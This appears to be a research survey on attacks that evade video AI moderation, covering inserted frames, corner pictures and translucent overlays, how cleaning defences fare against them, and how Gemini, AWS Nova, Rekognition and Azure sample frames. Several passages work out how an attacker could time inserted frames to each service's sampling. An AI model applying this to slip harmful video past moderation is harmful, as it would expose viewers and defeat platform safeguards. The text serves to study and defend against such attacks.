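VideoPure uses a diffusion model, which has learned to produce realistic video by removing noise a little at a time. Jiang and colleagues first convert a 32-frame clip into a compact form and add noise to it in six steps, using the noise predicted for the first frame in all the others. This covers faint disturbances but preserves the main shapes. As the diffusion model then removes the noise, the method pushes the result away from the exact values of the input, which contain the disturbance, and uses optical flow to keep neighbouring frames consistent. The process yields seven slightly different versions of the clip, and the final label is the one the recognition model gives most often.

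The researchers tested VideoPure against an attacker who knew the recognition model but not the defence, and who computed changes to the pixel values of at most 4 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. Without a defence, the models labelled 4 to 9 per cent of the attacked videos correctly. With VideoPure, they labelled 75 to 94 per cent correctly. *FMVP* (2026), which describes a newer video cleaner, reports more than 87 per cent against a similar attack.

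JPEG compression barely helped, leaving accuracy at 3 to 9 per cent. This makes it less likely that lossy compression protected Google's service from classic adversarial examples in 2017, although video compression may remove more than JPEG does.

Attackers who know about a defence can often adapt their attacks to get past it. In tests on web-shop pages, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) found that a model defended by JPEG compression kept 40 per cent accuracy when the attacker was unaware of the compression, but 8.3 per cent when the attacker took it into account. An attacker who inserts an ordinary photograph does not need to adapt to the defence.

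### Eleven defences on five models

Zhu and colleagues ran the largest test of whether cleaning helps when the attacker has not altered the pictures in the usual way. They studied missed content rather than label replacement. They took videos containing violence, crime or pornography that a video language model had failed to report, and checked whether the model reported it after a defence cleaned the sampled frames.

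They tested eleven defences on five open models, each reading 32 frames per video. Ten of the defences clean one picture at a time and cover all the approaches in the table above, and the eleventh is VideoPure. They left out adversarial training, in which developers retrain a model on altered examples, because they wanted defences that work without changing the model.

The videos were manipulated in five ways. Three of these, the full-screen clip, the corner picture and the see-through layer, came from the 2025 study of missed content. The other two interfere with samplers that choose frames by their relevance to the question.

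Five models, eleven defences, five manipulations and three content categories make 825 combinations. Zhu and colleagues tested each on 100 videos, all of which the undefended model had got wrong. Their measure is the harmful detection rate (HDR). For a defence *d*, it is

$$\text{HDR}(d) = \frac{\text{missed videos in which the model reports the content after cleaning}}{\text{all videos in which the model missed the content before cleaning}}$$

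The rate without a defence is zero by construction, so an HDR of 10 per cent means that the defence recovered 10 of 100 failures.

Most of the rates were zero or in single figures, and the average was about 4 per cent. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO averaged 0.1 per cent, so at least 140 of its 165 combinations scored exactly zero. The best rate was 42 per cent, which LLaVA-Video-32B reached with a patch-removal method called PAD, for pornography in a corner picture. The same model, defence and category gave the second-best rate, 41 per cent, under a different manipulation. The ten highest rates were all for pornography.

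The 42 per cent figure is hard to explain. PAD removes patches by looking for regions that do not belong to the scene, so if it had worked as intended on a corner picture, it should have removed the evidence.

### What made the difference

To find out which choices mattered most, the researchers split up the variation among the 825 rates. The share for each factor is

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variation between the averages for that factor}}{\text{total variation}}$$

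| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Model | 25.4% |
| Content category | 9.4% |
| Manipulation | 7.9% |
| Defence | 3.1% |
| Residual | 54.2% |

The choice of model affected detection about eight times as much as the choice of defence. LLaVA-Video-32B and VideoLLaMA3 had average detection rates of 8.2 and 7.9 per cent, and together they accounted for 78 per cent of all detections. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the choice of defence mattered least of the four factors.

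That is true on average, but 54 per cent of the variation is in the residual, which contains the effects of particular combinations as well as chance. With 100 videos per combination, chance should account for only about 8 of those 54 percentage points if the answers were independent. The rate therefore depends a lot on the particular combination of defence, model and content. For pornography in a corner picture on LLaVA-Video-32B, for example, it ranged from 5 per cent with one defence to 42 per cent with another. A provider that runs a single model would do better to test defences on it than to rely on the average.

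The design also leaves some doubt about what the small positive rates mean. The researchers attribute any rate above zero to the defence, because the undefended rate is zero. But they chose only failures, and some of those were probably close calls, so any slight change to the pixels could turn a few of them into a "yes", whether or not it cleaned the frames.

Zhu and colleagues did not report how often the models answered "yes" about harmless videos after cleaning. They also counted a refusal to answer as a "yes", assuming that the model's safety training had caused it. A defence that made a model more likely to answer "yes" or refuse would therefore have scored well even if it didn't help the model recognise harmful content. Because the model had missed every video in the test, the results also don't show whether cleaning made it miss content it would otherwise have reported.

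### Content that is sampled and still lost

Omission does not seem to be the main reason for the low rates. If it were, the defences should have done much better on suppression, but they did slightly worse. The average rate was 4.9 per cent for the three manipulations that aim at omission and 3.0 per cent for the corner picture and the see-through layer. With the see-through layer, most combinations stayed below 5 per cent, and the best reached 23 per cent.

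Not all harmful frames were omitted every time, so some reached the models in the first group. When all of them were omitted, the model received nothing harmful, so a "yes" could only have been a false alarm. The published rates do not separate the two cases.

The researchers then tested whether cleaning the frames makes the harmful content easier to recognise. They measured how closely the sampled frames matched descriptions of that content before and after each defence, using SigLIP, a model that turns pictures and phrases into lists of numbers that are similar when the phrase fits the picture. For omission, they took the gap between the best-matching frame and the median frame, since only about one frame showed the content. For suppression, they took the change in the match with the video's own category and subtracted the change for the other two categories, to cancel out any general shift.

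The match weakened in 20 of the 22 results and strengthened by 1.3 and 0.1 per cent in the other two. VideoPure weakened it most, by 21.1 per cent for omission and 29.3 per cent for suppression. PAD also weakened it, so its high detection rates on some combinations probably did not come from making the content clearer.

These losses are bad for moderation, but they suggest that strong cleaning could weaken the image of a car blended faintly into a wildlife scene, and so help against that version of the 2017 attack. Nobody has tested this either.

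The last test was of visual-token merging. LLaVA-Video-7B, for example, keeps 13 by 13 tokens per frame after merging, according to *Rethinking Visual Token Compression for Video Large Language Models* (2026). In the 2025 study by Cao and colleagues, the corner picture had a fifth of the frame's width and height, so it covered about 7 of those 169 tokens. The model's miss rate fell below 20 per cent only when the picture had half the frame's width and height, covering about 42 tokens.

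Zhu and colleagues switched off or reduced this compression in all five models and repeated the corner-picture and see-through-layer tests with the defences PAD and DiffPure. DiffPure cleans single pictures with a diffusion model. The average detection rate rose from 4.8 to 11.0 per cent. The table gives each model's average in the main test and the percentage-point change when it kept more tokens.

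| Model | Average HDR, main test | Change for crime | Change for pornography | Change for violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-32B | 8.2% | +17.0 | +14.8 | +6.2 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 7.9% | +4.8 | +28.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 2.4% | 0.0 | +4.0 | +2.5 |
| ShareGPT4Video | 2.0% | +0.2 | +2.2 | +4.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B-DPO | 0.1% | +6.5 | +6.8 | +0.2 |

This is the study's best evidence on suppression, because it changes the suspected cause directly. It shows that compression is one cause, but even without compression the models still missed 89 per cent of the videos. The researchers suggest that the weaker models gained little because their picture encoders hold no usable signal to begin with. The last row does not fit that explanation, because the model that had detected almost nothing gained more than 6 points in two categories.

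The researchers also did not report results for a model that keeps more tokens with no defence running, so it is unknown how much the two defences contributed. They did not check harmless videos either, although a model that receives far more tokens than usual may become more or less likely to answer "yes".

### Why the video cleaner did no better

VideoPure, the only defence that treated the frames as a sequence, averaged 3.4 per cent, against 4.2 per cent for the ten that cleaned each frame as a separate picture. It did especially badly on crime (1.6 per cent) and violence (1.4 per cent), where movement should matter, compared with 7.3 per cent for pornography.

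Zhu and colleagues attribute this to sparse sampling. VideoPure estimates motion between consecutive frames, but 32 frames spread over a two-minute video are almost four seconds apart. In that time a person may leave the scene or the video may cut to another shot, and then the estimate doesn't match any real motion.

The explanation is sound, but Jiang and colleagues' own results suggest that it's incomplete. When they removed the optical-flow step, VideoPure did exactly as well against one attack. Against another, which targets the order of frames, accuracy fell from 55.4 to 51.4 per cent if the attacker didn't know about the defence, and rose slightly if the attacker did. Losing the motion information should therefore have done little harm. The diffusion model is also designed for continuous video, which may explain some of the damage. The more basic problem is that VideoPure is meant to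 remove faint disturbances, and the harmful clips were not faint, so it would have had nothing of the right kind to remove even if the frames had been continuous.

A service could run VideoPure on every frame, including inserted ones, instead of on a sample. A car that appears for one frame in a video of animals breaks the continuity of motion, and VideoPure might blend it into the neighbouring frames. But the method is tuned to preserve the main shapes in each frame, which would include the car.

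### Coverage, detail and the weight of visual input

Zhu and colleagues propose changing how a system reads a video instead of cleaning the sampled frames. They want sampling to guarantee coverage, compression to preserve small and faint details, and the model to give visual input more weight. They also suggest a check that sends a video back for a closer look when sampling or compression has probably discarded something important. Of these ideas, they tested only the one about compression.

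Other studies have measured fuller coverage of a video's frames. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) describes a search for harmful videos of teenagers on two Chinese platforms. The researchers sampled each video at four rates, from 0.3 to 1 frame per second, and flagged it if any of the four results was "harmful". This method found up to 96.57 per cent of the harmful videos, though nobody was trying to evade the system.

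Comparing labels from different sampling rates might also expose label replacement. If a foreign frame is inserted at the start of every second, only one in seven frames sampled at 0.7 frames per second is foreign, so the labels should differ from those produced at one frame per second.

*Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compared several levels of checking on 599 computer-generated video streams. Each stream has 81 frames, which the generator releases in short chunks, and a check can stop the stream partway. The researchers counted how many harmful frames a viewer would see before the stream was stopped.

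| Check | Harmful frames shown per unsafe stream | Frames checked per harmless stream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 |
| Image model, 2 frames per second | 12.10 | 11.0 |
| Image model, 16 frames per second | 9.36 | 80.3 |
| Video language model, every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 |
| Video language model, when a cheap guard triggers it | 2.35 | 5.3 |
| Video language model, random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 |

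The streams ran at 16 frames per second, so the image model in the third row could check every frame, but it did only a little better than at 2 frames per second. Some harm is visible only in the order of events. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) also found that checking all 97 frames of a clip caught harm that sparse sampling had missed, but not harm that depended on the order of events. When people judged single frames from clips with order-dependent harm, they would have blocked 5.4 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent of frames from harmless clips.

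The lightweight guard gave the most promising result, because it came close to full checking with about a fifteenth of the computation. It reads the generator's internal values, which don't exist for a video that someone has filmed and uploaded, so a moderation service would need another trigger, such as a detector of inserted frames. The video language model also helped to decide which frames counted as harmful. This favours it in the table, but the ranking stayed the same with labels from a separate model.

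Preserving detail leaves room for fewer frames, but it may also make a model more robust. In tests on still pictures, *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that the fewer tokens a model kept, the more accuracy it lost when someone disturbed the input.

None of these studies measured the effect of giving visual input more weight. Zhu and colleagues attribute the see-through layer's success mainly to the dominance of language, and the corner picture's to compression. The published figures average the results for the two, so they don't show how much of the problem would be left for a change of weighting to solve once compression was removed.

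## What providers document and what has been seen in use

Google is closing the Video Intelligence API, the service that Hosseini and colleagues tested in 2017. According to Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations*, support ended on 14 September 2026 and the service will shut down on 14 September 2027, after which the 2017 tests can't be repeated on it. Google advises customers to move to Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models, which accept video as well as text, pictures and sound.

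A developer sends Gemini a video and a written request, such as one for a summary, and gets text back. By default, the model still receives one frame per second, the rate that Hosseini and colleagues inferred for the older service. Google's developer guide *Video understanding* warns that this rate can miss details during rapid motion or quick scene changes.

Unlike the 2017 service, Gemini also uses the soundtrack. If someone put pictures of a car at every sampled position in a narrated film about lions, the sampled frames would show only the car, but the narration would describe lions. The model's answer might still mention lions or point out the mismatch. Neither would happen if the film had no speech or other sounds that identified its subject.

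### Which frame of each second

The sampling rate alone doesn't show which frame of each second Gemini reads. In *How does Gemini process videos?*, a blogger tested this with a video of 20 numbers, shown at four per second. The upload used 1,316 tokens, close to the 1,290 needed for five frames at 258 tokens each. The blogger then asked two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to list all the numbers. Both listed only the 2nd, 6th, 10th, 14th and 18th.

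Each number stayed on screen for a quarter of a second, so the models were reading a frame between 0.25 and 0.5 seconds into each second. They would have missed a picture inserted in the first frame of every second, the placement that worked in 2017. The matching answers suggest that the position was fixed, although one short video is weak evidence.

The test is also much quicker than the 2017 test, which took 26 videos at 25 fps, because a model that can describe the frames it received reveals several sampled positions in one answer. If every frame carried a different number, a customer could in principle find the exact position the same way.

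### Changing the rate

Customers can set their own sampling rate in Gemini's default mode, which Google calls static. Google's guide gives an example of one frame every two seconds. A user named hengtime asked about higher rates in the thread *Any plans to increase FPS?* on Google's developer forum. A reply mentioned support for 60 fps, which the guide does not confirm.

If a customer sets the sampling rate to match the video's frame rate, the model should receive every frame, but the cost rises in proportion. The table uses Google's figures of 66 tokens per frame at low resolution and 258 otherwise, for one minute of video at 25 fps, not counting the audio.

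| Sampling rate | Frames read | Tokens at low resolution | Tokens at higher resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 60 | 3,960 | 15,480 |
| 5 per second | 300 | 19,800 | 77,400 |
| Every frame | 1,500 | 99,000 | 387,000 |

A model with a limit of one million tokens could process every frame of about ten minutes of video at low resolution, or about two and a half minutes at the higher one. But low resolution makes suppression more likely. A picture in the corner, a fifth as wide and a fifth as tall as the frame, would get about three of the frame's 66 tokens if the model spreads them evenly.

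It would be cheaper to submit the video twice at different rates and compare the answers, as a customer could with labels. But a language model can word its answers differently from one run to the next, so the customer would have to check whether the subject of the answers changed, not just the wording.

### Letting the model choose its frames

On 1 September 2026, Google launched an alternative to static sampling. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, explain that the model selects which parts of the video to load, at what frame rate, and whether to use pictures, sound or a transcript, based on the user's question. It can process one stretch, then go back for another at a higher frame rate. They list finding split-second changes as one use, because sampling at one frame per second easily misses them.

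Google reports that this "agentic" mode uses up to 88 per cent fewer tokens and improves accuracy by up to 7 per cent. The company measured this on standard video tests, so the results don't show how well the mode handles manipulated videos.

An attacker would find it harder to fill the sample with inserted frames, because the sampled positions now depend on the question and on what the model has already processed. But the savings come from loading less of the video, so the model could miss a harmful clip that static sampling would have caught. If a user asks for the main arguments of a lecture, for example, the model may work largely from the transcript and load only a few frames to check the slides. Choosing frames by relevance also gives an attacker something new to manipulate, as Cao and colleagues showed with other models.

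Static sampling remains the default. Google recommends it for short clips and for work that needs precision across every frame, but customers who need that precision must also raise the sampling rate.

Google plans to use the agentic mode in "Ask YouTube", a feature that answers viewers' questions about the video they are watching. A misleading answer would then reach ordinary viewers as well as the developers who buy the service. Google has not said that the feature will moderate uploads.

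### Amazon's services

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a family of models called Nova that accept video. According to AWS's *Multimodal understanding*, Nova 2 Lite samples one frame per second from videos of up to 16 minutes, and 960 frames spread over the whole video from longer ones. AWS points out that a 60 fps video should therefore give no better results than a 30 fps one. The model ignores the soundtrack, so narration could not correct a false impression from the pictures.

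The cap of 960 frames changes which positions the model samples. In an hour-long video, the samples are 3.75 seconds apart. If the model starts at the first frame, it samples at 0, 3.75, 7.5, 11.25 and 15 seconds, and only every fourth sample falls at the start of a second. A foreign frame at the start of every second would then make up a quarter of the sampled frames. In a 32-minute video, the samples are exactly two seconds apart, and the same foreign frames would make up all of them. An attacker would have to adjust the spacing of the inserted frames to the length of the video, and trimming the video afterwards could upset the alignment.

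AWS's figures conflict on this point. A table on the same page lists 1,200 frames for a 20-minute video and 2,700 for a 45-minute one, which is still one frame per second. The cap does appear in AWS's *Vision understanding prompting best practices*, the guide to the first version of Nova, where it is 960 frames for the Lite and Pro models and 3,200 for Premier.

For long videos, the older guide suggests splitting the file and analysing each part separately, which keeps the rate at one frame per second. If sampling restarts with each part, customers could randomise the sampled positions themselves by cutting the video at random points. This does not appear to be the purpose of the advice, and it would need testing.

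Amazon Rekognition returns labels with scores, much as Google's service did. *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* gives a processing rate of 5 fps for the function that watches live camera streams for people, pets and packages. This function processes up to two minutes of video after a camera detects motion. If the stream runs at 25 fps, the function reads one frame in five, so a single foreign frame at an unknown position has a 20 per cent chance of being read. Since the function sends an alert as soon as it finds one of the chosen objects, one such frame might be enough to cause a false alert, although the attacker would need to alter the camera's stream.

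An AWS example for labeling stored videos treats frames at two and four seconds as consecutive, which would mean one frame every two seconds, but the numbers may be only an illustration. Rekognition has a separate function that reports the exact frame where each shot starts and ends, for videos between 15 and 60 fps. A customer could use it to look for one-frame shots, provided the function doesn't discard them.

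### When every shot supplies a frame

Microsoft describes a different way of choosing frames for Azure Content Understanding, which turns recordings into searchable descriptions. As of November 2025, Microsoft warned in *Azure AI Content Understanding video solutions (preview)* that the service inspects about one frame per second and may miss "single-frame events". By June 2026, Microsoft's *AudioVisual analysis* stated that the service takes key frames at even intervals from each shot, with at least one from every shot, even those shorter than a second. A generative model then uses the key frames to fill in the information the customer requested, such as a summary or the name of a product.

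The two descriptions are compatible for ordinary footage. In a sample result Microsoft published for a 42.5-second video, key frames in the longest shot are often 1.04 seconds apart. The first shot lasts only 0.76 seconds and has one key frame, near its middle.

Foreign frames could have a much larger effect when a service samples by shot than when it samples at a fixed rate. Suppose a one-minute shot at 25 fps has one foreign frame in each second. If the service treats each foreign frame as a separate shot, the video now has 60 one-frame shots and 60 shots of original footage, each 24 frames long. If it reads one key frame from each shot, it has to read all 60 foreign frames, because a one-frame shot contains no other frame. They make up half of the sample, wherever in the second the attacker puts them. Under plain sampling at one frame per second, a foreign frame would have no effect in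 24 of the 25 possible positions.

Half of the sample was enough to replace all the video labels on Google's service in March 2017, although Microsoft's model may combine its frames differently. The result also depends on how the shot detector treats a foreign frame:

| What the detector does with each foreign frame | Shots in the minute | Likely foreign share of the key frames |
|---|---|---|
| Treats it as a separate shot | 120 | 50% |
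| Starts a one-second shot with it | 60 | 0%, if the key frame comes from the middle |
| Ignores it | 1 | About 4%, with key frames 1.04 seconds apart |

Google's service reported 60 shots in the 2017 building test, which fits the second row. The row that applies to Microsoft's service is unknown, so the whole argument is an inference that needs testing.

The sample result is another reason for caution, because its third shot runs from 33.24 to 39.52 seconds but there is no key frame between 31.96 and 40.28 seconds. If the list of key frames is complete, the service did not take a frame from every shot in that video. But Microsoft may have shortened the list for display. The file also dates from June 2025, so an earlier version of the service may have produced it.

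Microsoft states that every run produces the same shot boundaries and the same number of key frames, and that the key frames' times vary only slightly. An attacker could therefore test a video in advance and expect the service to select much the same frames later. The service returns the time of every key frame, so a customer can look at what the model received and could easily spot key frames that alternate between a lion and a car.

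Selecting frames by shot should also reduce omission, because a harmful clip that begins and ends with a cut would supply at least one key frame, however long the surrounding video is. This is less certain for a clip that fades in and out, because Microsoft warns that the detector may miss gradual transitions. Selecting frames by shot would not prevent suppression. According to the November 2025 page, the service shrinks each frame to 512 by 512 pixels and can lose small text and distant objects.

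Azure Video Indexer, another Microsoft service, looks for the frame that best represents each shot. Microsoft's *Scene, shot, keyframe detection insight overview* explains that the choice takes blur into account. If a sharp photograph of a car were inserted into fast-moving footage and ended up in the same shot, the service might choose it over the blurred original frames. Microsoft also warns that shot detection works poorly when a single camera never moves, as in much surveillance footage.

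### Five pictures in one second

Results from the GDELT Project, which uses software to analyse television news, suggest that Google's service also analysed more than one frame per second by 2020. GDELT ran the service on a CBS news broadcast of 23 January 2020. GDELT's *Video AI* describes one second of a film advertisement that contained five pictures: a medal, a veteran, a helicopter in close-up, a helicopter over the jungle and a memorial wall. The service labelled all five and placed each within the correct frames.

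If the service had read only the first frame of that second, as the 2017 rule implies, it could have labelled at most one of the five. GDELT calls the output frame-level, but Google Cloud documents a rate of one frame per second for frame labels. The precise start and end times therefore look more like those of shot labels. Perhaps Google's service, like Microsoft's, had started taking at least one frame from every shot.

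In that case, a foreign frame that counted as a shot could have affected the labels from any position. But at 30 fps, five pictures in one second last about six frames each, so the advertisement doesn't show that a one-frame shot would get its own label. GDELT also reports on only one second of one advertisement and did not publish the raw output with its account. Like the test with the numbers, GDELT's account is evidence about which frames a service reads. Neither repeated the 2017 manipulation, so they don't show whether foreign frames would still replace the labels.

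GDELT was mainly concerned about what happens when users simplify the results. Many video archives work in whole seconds, so GDELT rounds the labels' times for its researchers, which makes the five pictures seem to appear together. It did this throughout the Visual Global Entity Graph 2.0, a dataset of television news. In an altered wildlife film, the same rounding could put "Audi" and "Animal" in the same second and hide the alternation that would have revealed the insertion.

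### Clips of several seconds and single frames

Someone may splice a foreign clip of several seconds into an ordinary video instead of single frames. The next table compares a four-second clip with one foreign frame, both at 25 fps and at positions chosen without knowing how the service samples frames. For the first two services, the surrounding video is an hour long.

| Service | Gap between sampled frames | Frames read from a four-second clip | Chance of reading a single frame |
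|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, default mode | 1 second | 4 | 4% |
| Nova 2 Lite, with the 960-frame cap | 3.75 seconds | 1 or 2 | 1.1% |
| Azure Content Understanding, if the material counts as a separate shot | Varies with the shots | At least 1, probably 3 or 4 | 100% |
| Rekognition, live streams of up to two minutes | 0.2 seconds | 20 | 20% |

If the services work as documented, all four read at least one frame of the clip, although Nova could miss it in videos longer than about 64 minutes, where the gap between samples exceeds four seconds. Many of the open models in the 2025 study by Cao and colleagues could skip such a clip even in a two-minute video.

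Gemini may read the clip without reporting it. Four frames are about 0.1 per cent of the 3,600 it reads from an hour-long video, but would be nearly 7 per cent of those from a one-minute part. A moderator would do better to submit the video in short parts, or to ask directly about harmful content instead of requesting a summary.

The two kinds of insertion also differ in how a platform would learn of them. Viewers can clearly see a four-second clip and report when it appears, but they may be able to report a single frame only as a flash. To check such a report, a moderator would need to step through the video frame by frame or use software that compares every frame with its neighbours, because a service that samples once per second would probably skip the frame again.
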